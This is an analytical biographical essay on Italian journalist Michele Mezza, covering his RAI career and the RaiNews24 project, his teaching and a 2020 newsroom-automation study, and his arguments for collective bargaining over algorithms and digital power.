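# Michele Mezza: from RAI journalist to university teacher and writer on digital power

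## What did Michele Mezza do at RAI?

Michele Mezza is an Italian journalist, university teacher and writer. He worked for about forty years at RAI, Italy's state-owned public broadcaster, and drew up the project for its 24-hour news channel, RaiNews24. He also teaches at the University of Naples Federico II and has written a series of books for the publisher Donzelli on journalism, algorithms, war and artificial intelligence. Mezza was born near Naples, studied in Milan and was fifty-eight in February 2011, according to *It is the midgets that win on the Internet* (2011), an interview on the Lombardy local news site VareseNews.

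Much of what follows about Mezza's RAI career rests on two short author's notes, one on the cover of Mezza's *Algoritmi di libertà* (Donzelli, 2018) and the other introducing a conversation on the news site Startmag, *What I think about the Report-Ranucci case. Speaks Mezza (former Rai)*. Authors normally supply or at least approve such notes, so they are good evidence of how Mezza describes the career but weaker evidence of the career itself.

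### RAI, the parties and the radio newsrooms

Italians call the way parties shared out jobs at RAI *lottizzazione*, after the division of land into plots. L'Unità (1984), then the daily of the opposition Communist Party, gave a hostile but specific account of it. The Christian Democrats, who dominated the government, had been obliged to hand some functions at RAI to their Socialist allies. They then left those functions with little real power by working through people who answered directly to the director general. The parties fought through service orders that promoted, removed and replaced people. According to the newspaper, this left RAI with a mass of new management posts and a largely ungovernable structure.

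The same contest involved RAI's leadership. Sergio Zavoli, a celebrated RAI journalist, was its president from 1980 to 1986. According to Doppiozero, the Socialists had put him forward but were then unhappy with his independence, while he looked for a middle position between them and the Christian Democrats that was probably impossible.

RAI's radio had three newsrooms, GR1, GR2 and GR3 (GR stands for *giornale radio*, radio news). Each extra newsroom meant another editor and more deputies to appoint, and the way *lottizzazione* worked suggests that this was a reason to keep them apart. RAI's radio journalists reasoned in much the same way. When the board later considered splitting a single radio newsroom into several, their assembly voted unanimously for a state of agitation. Blitz Quotidiano reported that they dismissed the idea as a "pure multiplication of armchairs", an Italian idiom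 for top jobs.

### Radio: the Soviet Union, China and the 1993 plan

Mezza's early work was in radio news. The note in *Algoritmi di libertà* describes him as an *inviato* of the Giornale radio in the USSR and China. An *inviato* is a reporter sent out to cover a story, whereas a *corrispondente* lives in the country, so the note does not imply that Mezza ran a bureau in Moscow or Beijing. It gives no dates, but the Soviet assignments must predate the country's dissolution at the end of 1991. The Chinese ones could belong to almost any part of his radio years. No other account confirms either set of assignments, though an interviewer for La Voce di New York wrote in 2015 that Mezza had spent a lifetime at RAI "travelling half the world".

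In 1993, according to the same Donzelli note, which is again the only source for his part in it, Mezza "collaborated" on the plan to unify the radio newsrooms. The timing makes sense, though, because the practice of dividing up RAI's posts was under open attack that year. In November the Democratic Party of the Left, successor to the Communists, held a conference on the media. Its leader, Achille Occhetto, rejected both the technocrats and those who divided up the posts, and threatened a referendum if parliament did not change the broadcasting law. L'Unità's *No ai lottizzatori, no ai tecnocrati* (1993) reported that RAI's president, Claudio Demattè, attended, as did the vice-president of Fininvest, Silvio Berlusconi's television group.

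The merger of GR1, GR2 and GR3 went ahead. It shows in the career of another RAI journalist, Andrea Montanari, who, according to Luiss, joined "Giornale Radio 2" in 1991 and by 1994 was running the parliamentary desk of "Giornale Radio", whose name no longer had a number. Two decades later, when RAI's managers wanted to reorganise the television newsrooms, they used the merger as their model, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

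RAI journalists disagreed about the radio merger. In a letter to parliament's supervisory committee, printed by Blitz Quotidiano, the journalists of TG1, the news programme of RAI's first channel, called it a "dramatic failure" that had caused the audience to collapse and RAI to lose its lead in the market. They gave no figures in that passage, and they were fighting a merger of their own at the time. The radio journalists, who worked in the unified newsroom, resisted breaking it up, although they agreed that the stations' bulletins should differ more.

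The merger did not take the political parties out of RAI either. In October 1994 parliament was about to decide whether to reject the editorial plan of RAI's new president, Letizia Moratti. Garambois (1994) wrote in l'Unità that the Northern League and the opposition objected to the plan, and that the left wanted the latest appointments reviewed. A few days earlier the head of state had held up the budget until Berlusconi's government cut RAI's proposed broadcasting concession fee from 160 billion lire to 40 billion. None of this shows how much Mezza contributed to the 1993 plan, since "collaborated" could mean anything from writing a chapter to sitting on a working group.

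### The RaiNews24 project

Mezza's part in RaiNews24 is better documented. The Donzelli note dates the project to 1998, and the press was already writing about such a channel that spring. In May l'Unità (1998) listed a service with the working name "All news" among RAI's planned satellite services. It would carry news 24 hours a day and put in-depth material on the internet. By September l'Unità was complaining that there was no trace of the "Italian CNN" RAI had trumpeted. A likely reason, reported in the same article, is that RAI's board and IRI, the state holding company that owned RAI, seemed unwilling to spend more than 60 billion lire a year (about €31 million) on digital television as a whole.

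The channel went on air seven months later, at 6 am on 26 April 1999, with Roberto Morrione as director. Its first budget was 42 billion lire (about €22 million), of which 10 billion lire was for editorial costs. Until 19 May 2000 it broadcast live only from Monday to Friday and showed repeats at weekends, so it was not yet an all-news channel in the strict sense.

An all-news channel broadcasts continuously rather than working towards a bulletin at a fixed hour, as a conventional television newsroom does, and most of its practical needs follow from that. Journalists have to work through the night. Live links have to be cheap enough for constant use, and recorded items have to be easy to retrieve because journalists will need them again in an hour. The screen also has to make sense to viewers who tune in partway through a report, perhaps with the sound off.

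RaiNews24 tried to meet these needs with digital tools that were unusual in Italian television at the time. The most visible was the divided screen, designed by Giuseppe Rogolino. Video took up slightly less than half of the pixels, and the area around it showed the time, the main headlines, share and currency prices, the weather and the addresses of web pages with more on each story. The layout was built on HTML, the language of web pages, and could show up to three text fields and two videos at once.

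This had an economic side as well as an editorial one. A digital channel can send only a limited number of bits each second, and moving pictures use most of them because so much changes from frame to frame. Still text uses very few. Shrinking the moving picture reduced the capacity the channel needed and freed space on the screen for information viewers could read in silence. The channel also relied heavily on video conferencing to bring in correspondents and experts.

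### What became of the design

The best account of how the channel developed is the Camera dei deputati's transcript *Audizione del direttore di Rainews24*, the closest thing to an internal report on the project's results. It records the July 2007 testimony of Morrione's successor, Corradino Mineo, to parliament's supervisory committee. Mineo, who had been in the job for eight months, called the channel the "embryo" of an all-news service.

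The channel's digital core had worn out. RAI had bought the server eight years before, at about the time of the launch, and Mineo described it as a disaster. It could hold a finished item for no more than two hours before its memory clogged, so staff had to delete the item and retrieve it from RAI's central archive a fortnight later. Editing on it was a struggle. A new Sony system was coming, but the studio, which Mineo likened to a cupboard under the stairs, had three seats, fixed cameras, no camera operators and no director. Guests raised or lowered their chairs to stay in the frame.

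The newsroom had 104 journalists. Mineo was surprised at how good they were, but eight years of repetitive shifts had tired them. Many did their own filming and editing. Mineo thought this suited an investigation in Lebanon, where one reporter with a small camera might do better than a crew of three or four, but was ridiculous when a reporter had to hold the camera and conduct an interview at the same time. RAI's hiring rules required the channel to recruit from a pool of temporary staff who had been waiting for years, which made it hard to find people who knew English or wanted to learn to use a camera. The channel had about €9 million a year, not counting salaries, for international links, outside crews and short contracts.

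On ordinary television, RaiNews24 had 27 hours a week, in the small hours and early morning of weekdays on RAI's third channel, where it drew about 7 per cent of the audience against 34 per cent for TG1. On satellite, its commercial rival, Sky TG24, had about four viewers for each of RaiNews24's, down from ten when Mineo arrived. Sky also got to breaking news in Italy much faster, because it had an agreement with British Telecom for quick links, while RAI's outside-broadcast equipment suited big planned events. One member of the committee, Egidio Enrico Pedrini, sympathetically told the director of RaiNews24, RAI's all-news channel, that RAI lacked an all-news channel.

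The internet was the exception, as a third of the people who visited any of RAI's websites went to RaiNews24's. Mineo called it, with some embarrassment, RAI's battleship online. I would not read too much into a share of RAI's own web traffic, but it suggests that the link between television and the web, planned since 1998, was the part of the design that lasted best.

A full-screen design, also by Rogolino, had already replaced the divided screen in November 2006. When Italy moved to digital terrestrial television in 2010, RAI changed the channel's frequency and some viewers lost it. Blitz Quotidiano called the channel the Cinderella of the company, the poorest in staff, equipment and budget. RAI denied hiding it and said the move would widen its coverage. RAI began to invest seriously in the channel only in 2013, under another director, Monica Maggioni, when it merged the channel's newsroom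 with that of its teletext service and put the two on a single news website. The channel still broadcasts, as Rai News 24.

### Who did what

Sources describe Mezza's role in the channel differently. According to the Donzelli note, he drew up the project (*ha elaborato il progetto*). Startmag gives him more credit, writing that he "conceived and developed" it. In a May 2011 obituary of Morrione, Blitz Quotidiano wrote that Morrione founded the channel in 1999 "together with Michele Mezza".

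The obituary is the most useful of the three because it is about Morrione, and its writer had no obvious reason to mention Mezza unless people at RAI associated both men with the launch. It is evidence that Mezza had a central role, but not that he created the channel alone. Morrione had been at RAI since 1962 and had risen to deputy director of TG1. By the time of the launch he was at Rai International, the company's service for viewers abroad, and he went on to run the new channel for more than seven years.

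"Conceived" is the hardest of these words to defend. Combining a 24-hour news channel with the web was new for Italy in 1998, though the 24-hour channel itself was not a new idea, as the nickname "the Italian CNN" shows. The combination may well have been Mezza's contribution, since RAI announced it in the same year as his project and it fits his later interests, but l'Unità named no author when it described the plan. Rogolino designed the look of the screen. Mezza also worked at the channel after writing the plan. He told VareseNews in 2011 that his new book drew on ten years of work at RaiNews24 and in university teaching, but he did not say what his job at the channel had been.

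### New media, and leaving RAI

By February 2011 Mezza was RAI's "assistant director of new media", as VareseNews put it in English. The Italian title was probably *vicedirettore*, which is closer to deputy director. This is the only other senior post on record for him. The evidence for it is a single line introducing an interview, though the interview was published while he held the job. Neither author's note includes the post. It is unclear when he started or how many people he managed.

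Mezza had left active production by June 2015, when he told La Voce di New York that the production phase was over and that he had moved to the "second line", developing new kinds of teaching in Naples. If the forty years in the Startmag note are exact, and he left RAI between those two interviews, he must have joined between 1971 and 1975, at around twenty. That is possible for an Italian journalist of his generation, but the figure may be rounded up.

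## How did Mezza become a teacher, and what does Mezza think journalists should do?

Mezza was already teaching while he worked at RAI. In February 2011 he was teaching Theory and Technique of the New Media on the communication science degree at the University of Perugia. He probably taught on contract, since somebody with a senior job at RAI is unlikely to have held a permanent chair as well. VareseNews called him "Professor", but Italians use that title for almost anyone who teaches at a university. It is unclear when he began or stopped teaching.

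A group called Media senza mediatori ("Media without mediators") formed around Mezza at Perugia. It had more than 100 members, including students, teachers and media observers, and focused on the internet. A mediator here is someone who decides what the public learns about events, as journalists traditionally did. On the group's website, Mezza reworked the old saying about dwarfs who see far because they stand on the shoulders of giants. He argued that people on the web rely on an endless number of other dwarfs, who help them go faster rather than see further.

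### Federico II

Mezza told La Voce di New York in 2015 that his partners in the Naples teaching project were Federico II's rector, Manfredi, and the head of its Department of Social Sciences, Enrica Amaturo. They wanted to combine philosophy, mathematics, sociology and computing, and to train people to choose between algorithms and judge the values and language built into them. By 2020 he was *docente di culture digitali*, a teacher of digital cultures. The author's note that gives this title also puts his time at RAI at thirty-eight years rather than forty, which would mean he joined between 1973 and 1977.

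*Docente* can mean anyone from a full professor to someone hired for a single course. The department does hire outsiders by the course, according to two lists of contracts for 2025/26, Università degli Studi di Napoli Federico II's *Conferimenti incarichi di docenza mediante stipula di contratto di diritto privato* (2025) and *Conferimento incarichi di insegnamento a titolo retribuito* (2025). A typical course was 42 hours at €32 an hour, or €1,344 after the university's deductions. The journalism course went to Mirella Paolillo. Mezza is on neither list, but they cover only one round of hiring, and he may have taught under another arrangement.

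His age is better evidence that he teaches on contract. Italian professors normally retire at seventy, and Mezza, who was fifty-eight in early 2011, reached that age by early 2023. He could hardly have held a permanent chair when Startmag described him in 2026 as teaching at Federico II. He probably taught on contract in the earlier years too, since none of the notes about him mentions a chair and authors' notes rarely leave one out.

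### The 2020 study of newsroom automation

The best-documented product of the Naples years is a study of how Italian and foreign newsrooms were automating their work, published in *I nuovi percorsi della notizia* (Amaturo, Mezza and colleagues, 2020). The Order of Journalists, the professional body that keeps Italy's register of journalists, commissioned it from a Federico II observatory on the languages of multimedia journalism. The Order wanted to know which newsroom tasks software was taking over and what new jobs and hierarchies were appearing as a result.

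Amaturo directed the research and Mezza was its scientific coordinator. Three researchers, Rosanna Marino, Paola Napoli and Valentina Russo, did most of the work. Mezza also wrote two interpretive chapters and was an outside member of the Order's working group that had promoted the study. He therefore helped to pose the question, run the research and recommend what the profession should do in response.

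The first phase ran from October to December 2019. Napoli and Russo used online sources to list 35 software tools that news organisations used or had tested, mostly outside Italy, and sorted them by function, such as tracking trends, writing articles or moderating comments. The New York Times had automated six of the nine functions, and Le Monde two. Outside companies owned 58.8 per cent of the tools (a percentage that fits 34 tools better than 35). Marino also interviewed the editor of the news site Fanpage.it and a consultant at Echobox, which sells newspapers software for posting articles on social media.

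The second phase, from January to April 2020, coincided with the arrival of Covid-19 in Italy. Marino sent an online form to eleven more people in Italian news and communications. Eight said their organisation used automation, two said it did not and one did not know. They reported automation in these tasks:

| Task | Respondents, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Analysing online trends | 9 |
| Searching for data online | 8 |
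| Sending newsletters | 5 |
| Distributing news on the website and social media | 4 |
| Organising work inside the newsroom | 3 |
| Writing news | 1 |

The bottom row is probably the most reliable, because it matches the Echobox consultant's statement a few months earlier that he had never seen automated news writing in Italy. The rest is harder to interpret. Nine people reported automated trend analysis, but only eight had said that their organisation used automation, so at least one of them understood the word differently in the two questions. The eleven respondents also represented fewer than eleven newsrooms, since two worked for RAI, one had retired from la Repubblica and one worked in the press office of the Lombardy region. Marino chose them partly for their willingness to take part. I nuovi percorsi della notizia can't show how common automation was in Italian journalism, but it is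 useful as a set of informed opinions from just before ChatGPT, when the most advanced writing tool on the list was GPT-2, which the Guardian had tested.

Mezza was less cautious with the numbers than the researchers. In his first chapter he wrote, citing a first draft of the international research, that news organisations now managed 64 per cent of the European market directly through automated tools. The nearest figure in the published version is that 64.7 per cent of the "autonomous" tools, those able to do a whole task alone, were proprietary. If Mezza's claim came from this figure, he misread it badly, because it describes who owned the software on a short and mainly Anglo-American list.

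### From readers to platforms

Mezza's view of journalists' role had been changing for a decade by then. In 2011 he published *Sono le news, bellezza!*, subtitled "winners and losers in the war of digital speed", with Donzelli. In an interview with VareseNews about the book, he argued that readers had got ahead of journalists for the first time in history and were better equipped "in every sense of the word". He compared journalists to railway level-crossing keepers, who could go on strike after the crossings were automated without even their mothers noticing.

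The joke mixes up two ways of losing a job. Machines replaced the crossing keepers, but in Mezza's account of 2011 readers were overtaking journalists. If readers are the rivals, journalists can work with them, and Mezza later praised the Guardian for asking its readers to help analyse the files released by WikiLeaks. Most of his later proposals would instead give journalists some control over software, which they need if software is the rival.

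By 2015 he was more worried about the companies that own the software. *Giornalismi nella rete*, also from Donzelli, has a subtitle that translates as "so as not to be subjects of Facebook and Google". The danger, he told La Voce di New York, was that a few "samurai of the algorithm" would standardise how millions of people speak and think. The book came with QR codes linking to films and documents, a website he kept updating, and a Facebook page for readers' contributions.

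It appeared just as the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco was making headlines on the same topic. Eco had said, on receiving an honorary degree in Turin, that social media gave the right to speak to "legions of imbeciles" who used to speak only in bars, where they did no harm. Mezza replied through the news agency ANSA that being a subject was worse than being an imbecile and nearly always came first. He thought Eco should use his prestige to defend journalists' independence from the platforms rather than speak for a caste that had lost its monopoly on public speech. He also thought Eco had mistaken the internet for another mass medium, when it was closer to a public square, where people naturally meet both the clever and the stupid.

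Mezza rightly pointed out that Eco blamed the speakers and ignored the companies that decide who hears them. But Mezza did not address Eco's other complaint, about conspiracy theories such as the one in which Jesuits sank the Titanic. Both men could be right, because a platform can make its users dependent and also spread nonsense among them.

When asked how to make a reliable online newspaper, Mezza answered that it should not be a newspaper. There was already plenty of information online, so selecting and commenting were more useful than producing and laying out pages. When the New York Times and the Guardian decided to hand their articles to Facebook, he took it as a sign that the best papers knew they had to change, but he warned that Facebook could become the world's newsstand. The warning is better supported, since by late 2019 the Echobox consultant was telling Marino that European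 newsrooms were sick of dealing with social networks, especially Facebook, and wanted to invest as little in them as possible.

### What were people paying for?

In an interview with Santaniello (2022), *Live Chat con Michele Mezza su Net-war Ucraina*, Mezza gave an economic explanation for the decline of his profession, drawing on Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. According to Mezza, Shannon wrote that information means moving content from one point to another, "sometimes even with a meaning". Mezza argued that the value of journalists' work lay in moving content, although they had always believed they were paid for supplying the meaning. Once there were more efficient ways to move content, he said, the money stopped.

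Shannon's wording was slightly different. Mezza had quoted him more closely in the 2020 study, saying that the basic problem is to reproduce at one point a message selected at another, and that *often* the messages have a meaning. Changing "often" to "sometimes even" makes Shannon sound much more scornful of meaning than he was. He left meaning out because an engineer designing a telephone line does not need it. In his theory, a message that had probability *p* of being chosen carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether it decides who kicks off or who inherits a house. The formula gives the capacity a channel needs and has no bearing on what readers or advertisers will pay for.

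Mezza's economic point could still be right without Shannon. A printed newspaper sold its contents and their delivery together, and until the internet it was hard to tell which one buyers were paying for. Some evidence in the 2020 study supports him. During the first months of the pandemic, the New York Times website had about 74 per cent more visits than six months before and Le Monde's had about 66 per cent more, but across the industry the extra readers did not bring in matching advertising money. In a survey of 59 news organisations by Splice, a start-up that covers the Asian media business, 40 per cent expected to cut jobs within six months.

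The New York Times, which Mezza discusses at length in the same study, is an awkward case for his argument. In 2017 it set out a strategy of producing journalism good enough for several million people to pay for it. Its online subscribers are not paying for paper delivery. They may be paying for an unusually strong brand that few Italian papers could match, but they are certainly paying for content. Mezza's claim is broader than what he shows, which is that many publishers lost the income that came from controlling distribution.

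Mezza argues that because news used to be rare, expensive and private and is now abundant, free and public, journalists should spend less effort on finding things out and more on selecting and interpreting. This works only as long as somebody else still finds things out, for example by attending court hearings and council meetings.

### Should journalists master code?

Mezza's most demanding proposal is that journalists should master the computer code that now generates their sources. He told Santaniello that they must do this themselves rather than leave it to experts or consultants, because only someone who has mastered these systems can vouch for their output.

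Two years earlier, in the 2020 study, he had made a milder demand, that journalists should understand how an intelligent system is built and what risks it carries, without becoming substitute computer scientists. He proposed two new roles that union contracts would formally recognize. A "journalist-architect" would work out what systems a newsroom needs and how they could support new products. A "journalist-engineer" would find suppliers, negotiate with them and adapt what they sell, so that every purchase became a joint production with the newsroom. Trainees would spend part of their internships in technology companies or consultancies.

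This version is practical for a large organisation, but a small one would struggle. Echobox charged a small paper about €500 a month, and a single engineer's salary would cost several times that. Very large papers paid up to £15,000 a month and took between two and six months to negotiate a contract, so they have both the money and the reason to employ someone who understands what they are buying. Even they do not expect reporters to write software. When Napoli and Russo looked at vacancies, the Guardian was advertising for data engineers and data scientists, and the New York Times for software engineers. Hiring these specialists brought the skill in-house, which meets Mezza's objection to outsourcing.

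The stricter demand of 2022 is also hard to meet because most of the tools on the 2020 list belonged to outside companies, which have little reason to show customers their code. In a language model such as GPT-3, which Mezza mentioned in the same interview, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the system learned from text, and reading them would not help a reporter understand it. To find out whether such a system invents quotations or favours one party, a reporter has to test it on many cases and check the results, which takes patience and knowledge of the subject more than programming.

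At a talk in February 2026, reported in VareseNews' *Dati, algoritmi e sovranità* (2026), Mezza said that journalists no longer distribute information, because the news now chases the reader. He said they should become certifiers of "the languages of digital prostheses", by which he meant the tools people increasingly read, write and think with. He wanted people to govern these machines rather than refuse them. Certifiers need not have built the product themselves, but certification requires a published standard, access to the product and some penalty for failing. In the talk as VareseNews reported it, Mezza did not explain who would provide these.

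### Journalism and state security

Mezza wants journalists to have technical skills partly for national defence. In a hybrid war, where states combine military force with cyberattacks and disinformation, an enemy can attack a country by contaminating its news. Journalists then become part of national security, whether they know it or not. In the 2022 interview about his book *Net-war*, Mezza accepted that journalism integrated into cybersecurity loses its *terzietà*, its position as a neutral third party.

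Journalists would give up a lot by cooperating with a security agency in this way. A reporter whose newsroom shares technical information with the agency may expose confidential sources. Officials looking for hostile disinformation will sometimes find stories that are embarrassing but true, and they will have an interest in treating these as disinformation. The skills Mezza wants journalists to acquire could help them resist this pressure by letting them check an official's claim about a forged document themselves, but would also make them more useful to the agency.

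Mezza replies that new and "more sensitive" institutions must guarantee journalists' full professional autonomy, even as public bodies permanently monitor information. His model was Melani, a Swiss agency that he described as monitoring and listening to information. It is an odd choice, because Melani, whose German name means "reporting and analysis centre for information assurance", worked to protect computer systems and critical infrastructure from attacks such as malware and phishing. The threat to journalists' autonomy comes from public bodies judging whether articles are true, which an agency does not have to do to warn a newspaper about a hacked server.

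The reply therefore identifies the right problem but doesn't explain how to solve it. At a minimum, such an institution would need members whom the government could not appoint or dismiss, and it should have no access to journalists' sources. Mezza had reason to know how hard this is to arrange, because he spent his career at a public broadcaster where the political parties divided the jobs among themselves.

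RAI was in another dispute over a journalist's position in August 2026, when it removed Sigfrido Ranucci as presenter of *Report*, the investigative programme on its third channel. Giovanni Minoli, a former RAI executive, objected in Il Foglio's *Rai is wrong about Ranucci* (2026) that the company was creating a martyr. Ranucci then attacked the two new presenters on Facebook, according to LaPresse's *Report, Ranucci contro i nuovi conduttori Piervincenzi e Presutti* (2026). Mezza discussed the case for Startmag with Ruggero Po, another former RAI journalist. Startmag's introduction does not give either man's position, but Mezza was evidently still willing to comment in public on his old employer.

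## Who should control algorithms, according to Mezza?

Mezza's advice to journalists applies his wider argument that organised groups should bargain with the owners of digital systems over how those systems work. The argument grew partly out of regret. *Avevamo la luna* ("We had the moon", 2013) is about technological opportunities that Italy missed, and Mezza later blamed the left, including himself, for one of them. He writes in *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati* that in the mid-1970s companies turned software into private property while people who marched for the "centrality of the workers" took no interest.

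The bargaining proposal goes back at least to 2016, when Mezza was preparing two public meetings with Toni Muzi Falconi, a public relations specialist. In *Algoritmi*, the two men asked who "negotiates" the algorithm, with whom and in whose interest. They suggested that a technology company could use people's data for free if people could use its computing power for free. Free email and web search already come close to that, but the company sets the terms and can change them when it likes.

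By March 2017 the two had founded DigiDig, an online discussion community with a manifesto. According to Fondazione Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with responsible innovation, DigiDig's main demand was that if the big platforms were "a public space", as their owners maintained, the public should be able to understand and negotiate how they worked.

### Calculators and calculated

In *Algoritmi di libertà* (2018), Mezza divided society into *calcolanti* (the calculators), who control computation, and *calcolati* (the calculated), whose behaviour it records and steers. A person can belong to both groups. For example, a shopkeeper who pays Facebook to show adverts to people nearby uses Facebook's calculations about those people, while Facebook also makes calculations about the shopkeeper. By 2026, according to VareseNews, Mezza was telling an audience that every citizen is both at once.

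Mezza denies that algorithms are neutral, and traffic lights can illustrate why. Suppose twenty cars carrying 24 people are waiting on one road and a bus carrying 50 is waiting on the other. A program that minimises the waiting time of vehicles lets the cars go first, while one that minimises the waiting time of people gives priority to the bus. Both programs calculate correctly, but somebody chose what to minimise, and drivers who stop at the red light carry out that choice without knowing that anyone made it. Mezza quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who makes much the same point when he says that an algorithm converts meaning into behaviour and is "unknowingly executable".

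The owner of a large platform makes thousands of these choices, about what to rank first or how to label people. According to the publisher's summary, reprinted by Fondazione Bassetti, Mezza worried less about companies using data to influence what people buy than about people starting to think in the software's categories. That change in thinking is harder to test than an effect on shopping, and the summary includes no measure of it.

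Mezza proposed a new social contract over computation. Communities of users (cities, territories, universities, professions and consumer groups) would negotiate it with the owners, through open conflict if necessary. In a passage printed on the book's cover, he wrote that every law results from a conflict of interests and a social negotiation, and that nobody was conducting that negotiation in the society of algorithms. This was why he wanted a contract rather than just better rules.

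The preface is by Giulio Giorello, a philosopher of science at the University of Milan. Mezza had led a public conversation between Giorello and two other thinkers in November 2016, according to VareseNews' *Tra De Kerckove e Giorello, il protagonista è l’algoritmo* (2016). Giorello described the prize at stake as a new idea of freedom, in which an individual's power lies in moving from being calculated to being the calculator. VareseNews' *Gli algoritmi governano la nostra vita* (2018) quotes him as adding that algorithms are everywhere but are not all-powerful, and that we had learned this from mathematics because it can reflect on itself.

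Giorello was probably thinking of results such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Such limits do little to restrain platforms, which can rank news stories and price adverts without solving Turing's problem. The preface is more useful for showing Giorello's attitude. He wanted algorithms to become allies in people's emancipation, and Mezza has never argued for giving them up.

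### What the pandemic changed

*Il contagio dell'algoritmo* ("The contagion of the algorithm", 2020) made the argument more urgent and moved it towards the state. Mezza started from the idea, taken from the Nobel-winning malaria researcher Ronald Ross, that an epidemic is a mathematical emergency before it is a medical one. Whoever can calculate where infections will appear can act early. In an essay in the book, Andrea Crisanti, who studies infectious diseases, argued that only the technology platforms held the data needed for such predictions. Mezza called their computing centres "hyperstates" because they could both forecast and induce behaviour.

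Mezza concluded that public institutions should manage citizens' data, which Fondazione Bassetti summed up as giving power back to the public. He also concluded that citizens should become more competent with digital systems. He wanted politicians to interpret numbers in context rather than follow whatever an automatic system produced.

An unsigned article from the first weeks of the pandemic, Creatori di futuro's *La viralità della rete contro il coronavirus*, suggests how this might have worked. Its writer was part of a marketing and new media course at Federico II and may have been Mezza, though nothing in the article confirms this. Under the proposal, the government would negotiate access to the platforms' data, store it in a public cloud and combine it with records of mobile phone movements. Software would then search social media posts for words suggesting mild symptoms, adjusting for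 how people in each region talk about a cold. The aim was to find carriers without symptoms, although they would have the least reason to post about a cough. The article also dismissed demands for legal safeguards as pedantry, arguing that Google and Facebook were already profiling everyone.

Crisanti's best-known work is a study of the inhabitants of Vo', a small town near Padua that had one of Italy's first outbreaks. The study helped stop the virus spreading there, according to the European Investment Bank. It relied on testing people directly, which weakens the claim that only platforms could supply the indispensable data, although testing a whole country this way would have been far harder. Crisanti and Mezza later wrote *Caccia al virus* ("Hunting the virus", Donzelli, 2021) together, as Sapienza Università di Roma's *Gli algoritmi dell'informazione* (2021) records.

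### The debate at Fondazione Bassetti

Four people discussed the 2020 book with Mezza at an online event that October, which Anna Pellizzone summarised for the foundation. The most pointed reply came from Federica Lucivero, who researches ethics and data at Oxford. Lucivero agreed that the state had played a secondary role in handling pandemic data but said it had chosen that role. In Lucivero's view, a compulsory contact-tracing app that recorded location would have been more effective and would have obliged the authorities to take responsibility for it and for people without suitable phones. Instead, the authorities left the decision to individuals and presented this as respect for freedom. Lucivero's research on the app used in England had also found people who doubted that public institutions could run it, which is a problem for anyone who wants those institutions to manage more data.

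Manuela Pizzagalli, a biomedical engineer and chief operating officer of the Politecnico di Milano's foundation, disagreed with Mezza, arguing that technology is neutral in itself but its application is not. In the traffic-light example, this would make the method of minimising neutral and the choice between cars and people political. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because the system a city buys already includes that choice. Pizzagalli thought any negotiation would depend on education, starting with the teachers.

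Aldo Bonomi, who founded the research consortium AASTER, wanted local communities to have more control, and said the pandemic had shown that neighbourhood medicine was missing. He said, with a pun on the Italian verb *contare* (both "to count" and "to matter"), that people were tired of being counted and wanted to count a little more.

Piero Bassetti, the foundation's president, drew on the book's subtitle, "The Ides of March of the pandemic", to compare the inventors of computing to Brutus and Cassius, who killed a tyrant believing they were killing tyranny, and prepared the way for Augustus. The inventors, he said, did not foresee that numbers, once there were enough of them, would describe things as well as count them. Bassetti concluded that politics must move from controlling legitimate violence to controlling legitimate knowledge. Mezza did not want to go that far towards a strong state.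 He told the meeting that regulation was one way to respond to the platforms, but that communities demanding transparent, shared and permanently negotiable systems would be more effective.

### Why law is not enough

Mezza developed that preference in the 2023 essay, written for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a left-wing research centre in Rome. He was replying to a manifesto on freeing knowledge to reduce inequality, which the economist Fabrizio Barca had presented in the magazine L'Espresso. Mezza welcomed the manifesto but thought it covered only the first step.

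Mezza granted that law matters. European rules on data protection and digital services hinder the platforms, and he thought even a slight intervention by Italy's privacy authority had shown this. He quoted the nineteenth-century French priest Lacordaire, who held that between the strong and the weak, freedom oppresses and law liberates. But Mezza wrote that law "is a precondition, it does not solve".

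Mezza cited as evidence Italy's workers' statute of 1970, which protected employees against unfair dismissal and gave unions rights inside the workplace. He argued that these rights would have had no practical effect without the factory councils, elected bodies that grew out of the strikes of autumn 1969 and pressed the claims plant by plant. He saw Barca's proposals as the equivalent of the statute and asked who would do the work of the councils and of the FLM, the metalworkers' federation. He added that industrial processes used to change over five or ten years but now change every quarter, too fast for legislators.

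The history supports Mezza only in part. Article 4 of the statute restricted equipment that could monitor workers at a distance. An employer who needed such equipment for other reasons had to seek an agreement with the union representatives first. This is very close to negotiating an algorithm, and the law required employers to do it. The statute also strengthened the councils that made it effective.

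Mezza then asked where to bargain, and answered with a proverb that hunters should wait for jaguars at the ponds where the animals drink rather than chase them across the savannah. He identified two such places. The first is the point where basic research turns into products, because companies decide there what the knowledge will be used for. The second is language, where the products affect how people think.

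He also rejected the idea that Italy or Europe mainly needs its own technology giants. "We do not lack an IRI of the algorithm," he wrote, adding that, if anything, a Legacoop was missing. IRI, RAI's old parent company, also owned much of Italian industry, so a digital IRI would build public rivals to Google. Legacoop is a federation of member-owned cooperatives, and a digital version would help users reprogram and adapt products already on the market. This would cost much less than building a rival, but would work only with software that the supplier allows others to modify.

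Mezza named cities, universities and professions to replace the workers, consumers and users of earlier struggles, whom he called "ineffective categories". He had dropped the consumer groups he listed in 2018. Unions had looked more promising that year, when Susanna Camusso, leader of the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, put bargaining over algorithms at the centre of union policy, according to VareseNews. By 2023 Mezza was complaining that the CGIL's congress had completely ignored the social effects of artificial intelligence.

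### Can a company patent an algorithm?

Mezza supported his claim that computation belongs to society with a legal argument. He wrote that nobody can patent an algorithm because it is always part of a collective work.

The European Patent Convention excludes "mathematical methods" and "programs for computers" only where an application concerns them "as such", according to the text in the European Patent Office (EPO)'s *Patentability*. The excluded items share a substantial lack of technical character, according to the EPO's *Patent protection for technical inventions*. The reason for excluding them has nothing to do with collective authorship.

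Mondaq's *New EPO guidelines on mathematical methods, AI and machine learning* explains that an applicant can get past the exclusion by claiming a computer that runs the method. The examiner then assesses whether the invention is inventive, counting only the features that contribute to its technical character. A new way of controlling a machine might pass, but a new way of pricing adverts would probably fail. Mezza is therefore right about a bare formula but wrong about many of the algorithms that companies use.

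Patents may not be Mezza's main obstacle, because an applicant has to publish how the invention works. The European Patent Office's latest guidelines remind applicants to disclose mathematical methods and training data in enough detail, according to Mondaq's *2026 EPO Guidelines*. A company that wants to keep the public from examining its ranking system is better off keeping it secret than patenting it.

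### Public data without state control

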